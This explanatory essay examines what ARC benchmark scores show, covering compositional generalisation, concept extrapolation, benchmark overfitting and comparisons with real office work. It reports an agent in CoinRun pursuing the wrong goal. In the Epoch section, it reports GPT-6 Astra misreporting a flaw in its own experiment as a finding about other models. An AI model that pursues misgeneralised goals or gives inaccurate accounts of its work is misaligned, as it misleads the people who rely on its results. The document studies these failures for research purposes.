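These figures are close partly because the researchers, to imitate people, mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. When the best version of the network gave its most probable answer each time, it made no mistakes on this task. The experiment is better evidence that an ordinary network can learn to combine words reliably than that it does so the way people do.

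On SCAN, the method cut the error rate to under 1% with "jump" left out. The researchers had repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during training, so a word with few examples was not unusual. These tests covered new words and new combinations of words but not new sentence structures.

The result shows that neural networks can generalise in this way, but not that they would do so without being prepared for it. The particular word in the test was new to the network, but Lake and Baroni knew what kind of problem it would face and had given it a great deal of practice with new words. They say that their method models the skills of adults, not how people acquire them.

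### Three grid rules at once

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, carried the method over to coloured grids. In each episode, three features of an object determine what happens to it: its shape, its colour, and whether a certain other object is nearby. For example:

- L-shaped objects move down one cell
- green objects flip over
- objects that share the grid with a grey diagonal grow upwards by one row

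A green L therefore moves and flips. The solver gets twelve examples, six with one feature and six with two, and then has to work out what happens when all three are present, as with a green L next to a grey diagonal. As in the language experiments, the features have different effects in each episode.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 episodes, leaving out certain combinations of three operations. For example, the training might combine a move, a rotation and a reflection, while the test combines a move, a rotation and an extension.

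For comparison, they ran an easier version in which the solver sees three examples of the full combination, as in an ordinary ARC task.

| Model | Examples of the full combination | Only simpler examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with test-time training | Not tested | 78.2% |
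| Mondorf and colleagues' network | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small network averaged 86.7% over four different choices of what to leave out. The ARChitects' 8-billion-parameter model shows that an ordinary ARC score is a poor measure of this ability. It was nearly perfect when it saw the whole combination, but failed almost completely when it had to assemble the combination from parts. After test-time training on the simpler examples of each episode, none of which had all three features, it matched the small network.

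The comparison with general-purpose models is less informative. These models had no practice with the episodes, while the small network had trained on nothing else, and o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning effort. More than 30% of o3-mini's errors came from applying only one of the three operations, and a model that reasoned for longer might apply the other two. All three general-purpose models are also now old.

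The small network also seems to depend on seeing examples that combine two of the three features. Without the one-feature examples, its average fell only to 75.3%, but without the two-feature examples it fell to 21.0%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three separate operations is harder than extending a pair. The pairs may also help because only they can show which operation comes first. Flipping an object and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it and then flipping it.

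### When two features stop agreeing

All these tests have an obvious right answer, at least to a person, but a test has none when the training data fits two concepts equally well and the two give different answers on the test.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, and colleagues study this case as "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one. Its main example is death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. An automated police officer that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons. Franklin and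 colleagues call such a breakdown "model splintering". They think that almost every concept outside mathematics can break down this way, because most concepts stand for a bundle of features that happen to occur together.

Physics has examples as well. AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) mentions mass, a concept that people have to extend when they learn that the world obeys special relativity.

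Aligned AI introduced a benchmark for this problem, called HappyFaces, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Every image is a photograph of a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The system also gets unlabelled images, in which some smiling faces have "SAD" and some unsmiling ones have "HAPPY".

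Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled images of faces in which the expression always matches the word written on the image, and is then shown a smiling face with the word "SAD". An ordinary network would probably classify it by the word, which is more prominent. That is a mistake if the developers wanted to recognise emotions, but correct if they wanted to read text. A classifier that uses the expression and one that uses the word both fit every training label, so neither further training on those images nor an accuracy score on more images of the same kind can show which one the developers meant.

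In a real case from radiology, researchers trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but it learned to detect the drains that doctors insert to treat them. It did well on patients who were already being treated, who least need a diagnosis.

### Keeping both answers and asking

HappyFaces requires a system to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. The score is their average accuracy on images in which all four combinations of word and expression are equally common. If both classifiers used only the word, the word classifier would always be right and the expression classifier would be right half the time, for an average of 75%. Only a score above that is evidence that the system has learned to distinguish the two concepts.

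DivDis, a method from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, can do this. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a classifier in its own right. All of them have to fit the labelled images. On the unlabelled ones, training pushes the heads' answers apart by reducing their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer $\hat{y}_i$ reveals about another's, $\hat{y}_j$:

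$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\ \|\ p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could always give the opposite of another's answer while both still relied on the word.

Next, the method finds the unlabelled images on which the heads' predictions differ most, and a person labels a few of them. Lee and colleagues give the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. In tests where the two features always agreed in the labelled data, DivDis with four such labels did better than two methods that retrained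 a network on 128.

DivDis works best on HappyFaces when the word and the expression conflict in about half of the unlabelled images, because its formula penalises mutual information between classifiers. At 50%, the word doesn't help predict the expression, so the two correct classifiers have zero mutual information. If only 10% of the images conflict, the word still predicts the expression nine times out of ten, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. DivDis then penalises the pair of classifiers it should find. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% at that conflict rate, but the company hadn't published the method when it announced the result.

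A commenter on the announcement doubted that this was still a test of extrapolation, because one could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify the two groups where word and expression agree, and pair each of these with one of the other two groups, in both possible ways. The objection is fair, since a system that has seen the conflicting images, even without labels, isn't facing unknown conditions. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a simple model of monitoring a system already in use, which does receive unlabelled data from new conditions. A harder problem is that real images differ in far more than two ways, while two heads are enough for HappyFaces only because its designers decided that there were two features to find.

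### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal in the same way. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the far left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

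Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from an ordinary loss of skill. If someone distorts the contrast of the picture, the agent can no longer play properly. When the coin moves, it plays well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin, $R'$ a reward for reaching the end, $E$ the training levels and $E'$ the new ones. If $\pi$ is the agent's behaviour and $\pi^R$ the best behaviour for reward $R$, the definition of goal misgeneralisation is:

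$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E} \qquad\text{but}\qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

The two goals require the same behaviour on the training levels but different behaviour on the new ones, where the agent acts as if it had been rewarded for reaching the end.

A score alone hardly reveals whether an agent has learned the intended concept. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels. A program that only makes random moves to the right collected it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's coins were simply on its way. Watching the agent play showed that it wasn't seeking the coin, because it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

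Armstrong and colleagues then applied ACE, a proprietary method of Aligned AI. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without rewards, and ACE compared the agent's observations with the training levels to produce two candidate goals. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. This rose to 71.7% when a person picked the right goal after seeing a picture illustrating each one.

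That improvement required only one human choice between two pictures. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine it, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent would do if trained with real rewards on levels with the coin in random places. Without that figure, it's unclear whether their agent missed the remaining coins because it had the wrong goal or because it lacked the skill to reach them.

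### Where ARC differs

PGM, SCAN and CoinRun keep the rule and change the conditions. ARC's grid puzzles do roughly the reverse, with a new rule for each task but the same format throughout. A high ARC score is therefore good evidence that a system can find new rules in a familiar setting, but weaker evidence that it can still apply a rule when the setting changes. GPT-5.2 was less accurate when symbols replaced ARC's numerals, which also suggests that success in one setting may not fully carry over to another.

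A single ARC task can still involve extrapolation, since its test grid may be larger than the demonstration grids or contain a different kind of object. In the inside-the-box puzzle, the two rules give the same answer for every rectangular box, just as the facial expression and the word match in every labelled HappyFaces photograph.

HappyFaces is deliberately ambiguous and gives full marks only to a system that finds both readings. An ARC task counts only one reading as correct. When Mondorf and colleagues found ambiguous puzzles in ConceptARC-100, they corrected them.

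ARC's approach makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a machine selects the same rules that people would. Nearly everyone would choose the same reading of a box puzzle, and a machine that also selects that reading will often be right about what people want from it. The X-ray network's developers had a clear intention, but their labels didn't capture it. The network would have been more useful if it had reported that two readings fit the labels and prompted the developers to choose between them, but ARC's scoring gives no credit for doing this.

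ARC-AGI-3 is closer to CoinRun because a player carries what it learned on one level of a game to the next, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with its false idea about clicking. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which gets no rewards on the new levels, a player in ARC-AGI-3 can notice that the level hasn't ended and try something else.

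## What does a high ARC score show about general intelligence?

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system's ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. No benchmark covers every skill, so a high ARC score is evidence of general intelligence only if systems that do well on ARC also tend to do well at things ARC doesn't test.

### ARC's record

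From 2019 to 2024, developers kept raising language models' benchmark scores by training larger models on more text. This hardly helped on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the semi-private tasks in 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when reasoning models arrived, and models of this kind later reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time that showed precisely when reasoning ability emerged. It also links rising ARC-AGI-2 scores to the success of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

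The long run of low scores is better evidence than the jumps. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 several months before GPT-3, so he can't have picked the puzzles because large language models failed them. But ARC Prize chose the later generations partly because they were hard for AI. Scores on a test chosen that way will probably rise with almost any better model, so a rise is weak evidence of what improved.

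ARC scores have also been misleading in both directions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI pointed out that the same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether every network that no single broken link could split has a set of closed loops that together cover each link exactly twice. The harness explains part of the low score, but a reader who knew only the score would have badly underestimated the model.

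Conversely, a system can score well on ARC without being general. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, yet a copy trained for ARC can only solve grid puzzles. Engineering can also raise a score without making a system more general. For example, Frieder's system includes a small second model that drafts text for the main one to check. This makes the system faster, which helps under the competition's time limit, but doesn't improve its understanding of the puzzles.

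A given score is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence when it comes from a general-purpose model than when it comes from a system built for ARC. ARC Prize makes the same distinction, and reserves its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. But nobody outside a company can be sure that its model hasn't been prepared in this way.

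### Practice that covers the hidden puzzles

Withholding the test tasks prevents ordinary contamination, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can train a model for them without a leak. The developer has a model invent and solve puzzles in ARC's style, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If these included boxes with gaps, boxes within boxes and L-shaped boxes, a hidden puzzle about enclosure would differ only slightly from those the model had already worked through. In Chollet's formula, the model would have more experience and less difficulty generalising, but the score would not reflect either change.

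Dense practice can make a high ARC score much weaker evidence of general ability, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model adapts well to unfamiliar problems in general. Such a model would have a 90% chance of scoring above 85% on ARC, and a narrower model would have a 5% chance. A score above 85% then raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 82%. If dense practice gives the narrower model a 60% chance of such a score, the same result raises the estimate only to 27%.

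ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its published evidence is a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think that includes the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only numerals and didn't mention ARC or colours, but 3 is green and 6 is magenta in the official display of ARC puzzles. This isn't a general convention in computing, as the usual colour codes for text terminals make 3 yellow and 6 cyan. A model that picked two different colours at random from the ten would get both right only one time in 90.

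So Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC material and recognised the format from the numbers alone. That doesn't show that it had seen any hidden task, because the colour code appears in public papers and software, and developers are allowed to train on the public tasks. The line also doesn't show that Google generated millions of puzzles, or how many points Gemini gained from the familiarity. In its analysis of 2025, ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the overfitting was intentional and is "not precisely sure how much" it helps. Another model, GPT-5.2, lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and eight on ARC-AGI-2 in the experiment that replaced ARC's numerals with symbols, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

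ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games unlike the public ones, so even training on a million copies of the public games would not cover what the test contains. This protects less well against practice on games of the same general type, because a company can invent thousands of small games with unstated rules, and some may resemble the hidden ones by chance. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says that the official leaderboard will discount it "to the extent possible". ARC Prize's ability to do so is limited because companies don't publish their training data. The best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months, and outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from better general abilities and how much from practice on similar games.

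The offline competition rules out leaked games, because its private set never passes through a company's servers. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, so leaks are unlikely to explain most of the progress. The score could still reflect practice, since entrants are free to prepare for games of this type.

### Is ARC only trial and error?

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) raise a different objection, which would hold even if no model had trained on an ARC puzzle. Both work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023. They accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, but argue that the puzzles don't test for intelligence, for two reasons.

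An ARC task comes with its problem already defined. Someone planning a journey has to decide what matters, such as price and time, before comparing routes, but an ARC solver knows in advance that it must find the simplest rule that turns one grid into another. Pfister and Jud think a small, fixed set of operations is enough to build all such rules, so the solver only has to find the right combination.

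The other reason is that a solver can test any number of combinations on the demonstrations before it submits an answer. Real-world tasks rarely allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake can cause a serious accident. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud conclude that the o3 preview scored 88% by using knowledge and computing power in a massive search, which they think cannot be a basis for AGI.

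Pfister and Jud are right that being able to check rules freely makes ARC's grid puzzles easier than most real problems, and this is why loops that propose and test rules work so well on them. Their claim that trying combinations of known operations is enough is less convincing. Wind's 2020 program used only this method and solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Case and Danger's program, which also has no neural network, reached 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2. If the claim were true, such programs should have done much better. A complete set of operations is also evidently not easy to write down. Pfister and Jud themselves point out that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits logical operations such as "and" and "or", which several tasks need, and leaves it unclear whether multiplication or prime numbers count.

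Their description of o3 also no longer fits current models, because high scores now cost much less. They put o3's cost at $3,460 per task, and ARC Prize's later estimate was higher. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 71.7% of tasks on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark at $2.39 per task.

ARC-AGI-3 answers more of the objection. Its games have no stated goal, so the player has to define the problem, and every experiment uses up an action. Models still practice in simulations, but they write the simulations themselves after working out a game's rules by playing. Pfister and Jud said that simulation doesn't work for tasks whose conditions are unknown, but it works in these games because a model can learn the conditions first. However, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and many mistakes add only a few actions, whereas a real-world mistake such as a car accident can't be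 undone.

Pfister and Jud propose replacing ARC with a test in about ten simulated worlds that the system knows nothing about beforehand. In one it might control a robot that has to build a shelter on Mars, and in another it might have to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. The score would depend on how efficiently the system reached its goals, and no system would enter the same world twice. This benchmark, which they have only outlined, would be much more varied than ARC, and knowledge of the human world would help much less. But they accept that people might not understand some of the worlds. There would then be no human result to compare with, and a high score couldn't show that a machine had matched human learning.

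Melanie Mitchell questions what a correct answer proves, and wants to see a solver use a concept in many settings before crediting it with the concept. *PotARCin* applied that standard with five-part tests, and models that drew most of the ordinary grids correctly often failed at least one part. These failures matter if the question is whether a system can acquire any skill a person can, even if much of the problem was unreliability, as defenders of the models can argue.

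### One ability or ten?

Another way to measure general intelligence is to test many abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and adapt psychologists' tests for each one. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

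| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

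ARC's grid puzzles would belong mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven points higher than GPT-4. A perfect score in that category would contribute only a tenth of the total. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which grid puzzles would not have revealed.

The total depends on weighting the ten scores equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average for this reason. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

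The battery also measures something different from ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the ten abilities cover many domains but don't require a system to handle conditions unlike its training. A system could do well by preparing thoroughly in all ten. ARC tests whether a system can handle new rules, but only in one narrow setting, so neither test can replace the other. The battery results are from 2025, and current models would presumably score higher.

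### Puzzles, proofs and paid work

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own context-management features. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how the same model did on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded each result against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

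Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back each of those pieces of work. The missing 35% also tended to be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

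A month later, in a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Their best ARC-AGI-3 scores are also close, at 100% and 97.7%. Near the top of the scale, then, ARC-AGI-3 scores don't reflect a difference in work performance that an employer would notice.

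Results on freelance work are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work on real projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 matched or beat the professional on 8.3% of projects, and the best model, Fable 5, on 15.8%. The best result when the index first appeared was 2.5%. Progress is fast, but a model that solves about 70% of ARC-AGI-2 can still fail more than 90% of these projects.

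Faisal reports that ARC Prize's review of 2026 points to AI proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, including OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. ARC Prize thinks these results draw on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

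It may seem odd that such models can't reliably produce an acceptable chart. The tasks differ less in difficulty than in how clearly they are defined:

| | ARC-AGI-3 game | Open mathematical problem | Office task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hidden, but fixed | Stated exactly | Stated loosely |
| Feedback | After every action | From checking each step of the proof | Mostly from a person, at the end |
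| Knowledge needed | Basic notions | A great deal, nearly all of it published | Habits and preferences, many of them unwritten |

*ARC Prize 2025* had offered an explanation that fits this pattern. It says that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training covered the subject well enough and their answers can be verified. Mathematics and ARC's puzzles meet both conditions, and a game confirms success by moving to the next level. Astra had no comparable check to show that its experiment was faulty. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

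The same report also says that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast seems overstated, since a person who has never studied number theory can't reason about the Riemann hypothesis either. But people do learn an employer's preferences from just a few examples, which is the sort of learning Chollet wanted to measure.

Failing an office task doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence. ARC compares models with untrained members of the public, while Epoch compares them with its own specialists, and most of the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 would presumably fail Epoch's tasks too. The two results do show that a model can beat untrained people at learning small games without yet being a satisfactory employee. The office tasks that models fail also change over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually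 got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Models' strengths also vary within technical work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A single score for general ability, from ARC or another benchmark, is a poor guide to which model suits a particular job.

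### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

ARC Prize doesn't claim that any model has reached AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%, though it called the model a step change. The benchmark's games lack the complexity of the real world because they are small and deterministic, and each has a definite end.

Its definition also includes efficiency, and how Astra compares with people depends on whether one counts actions or cost. Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, but its 99.9% run cost $342 per game, more than 25 times what ARC Prize paid a human tester before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. That comparison favors people because the model's price also covers hardware and staff, but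 only a very large correction would close the gap.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had said in September it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

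ARC Prize could be criticized for changing the test whenever a machine passes it. The foundation doesn't deny this, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". The foundation also has a stopping rule, which Chollet stated in December 2024, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-2. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Under this rule, no single benchmark can confirm AGI, but each new one that is easy for people and hard for machines shows that it hasn't arrived.

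Searching for new tasks that people do better than models is a sound way to look for remaining weaknesses, and replacing a saturated test is ordinary good practice, since a test on which everyone scores 98% no longer measures much. But this approach has two defects as a way of measuring progress. First, the generations of ARC don't share a scale, so nobody can say whether going from 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2 was a bigger advance than going from 0.5% to 81% on ARC-AGI-3. Second, the stopping rule depends on how hard the designers look. With enough effort, they might always find some odd task that people do better, even after the difference has stopped mattering. The ten-ability battery avoids the second problem because its list of abilities comes from a theory of human intelligence that predates the dispute, and nobody can quietly change the list after seeing a model's results.

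The time models took to reach a high score on each version of ARC is more informative than any one score. A model reached 88% on ARC-AGI-1 after five years. One passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after 16 months, and one reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months, with help from its developer's software. If Chollet's rule is right, these intervals should shrink as AGI approaches, but they could also be shrinking because companies have become faster at preparing for ARC's tests.

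ARC-AGI-4 may not fit the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people, because few people easily come up with ideas that are new to everyone. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for inventions on that level, ordinary testers will fail it and the comparison with people will be lost. If it asks for small inventions that anyone makes, such as a new use for a tool or a new rule for a game, it could keep the comparison. Its designers would then have to decide how to score answers that nobody wrote down in advance, a problem they have so far avoided by requiring an exact match with a stored grid.
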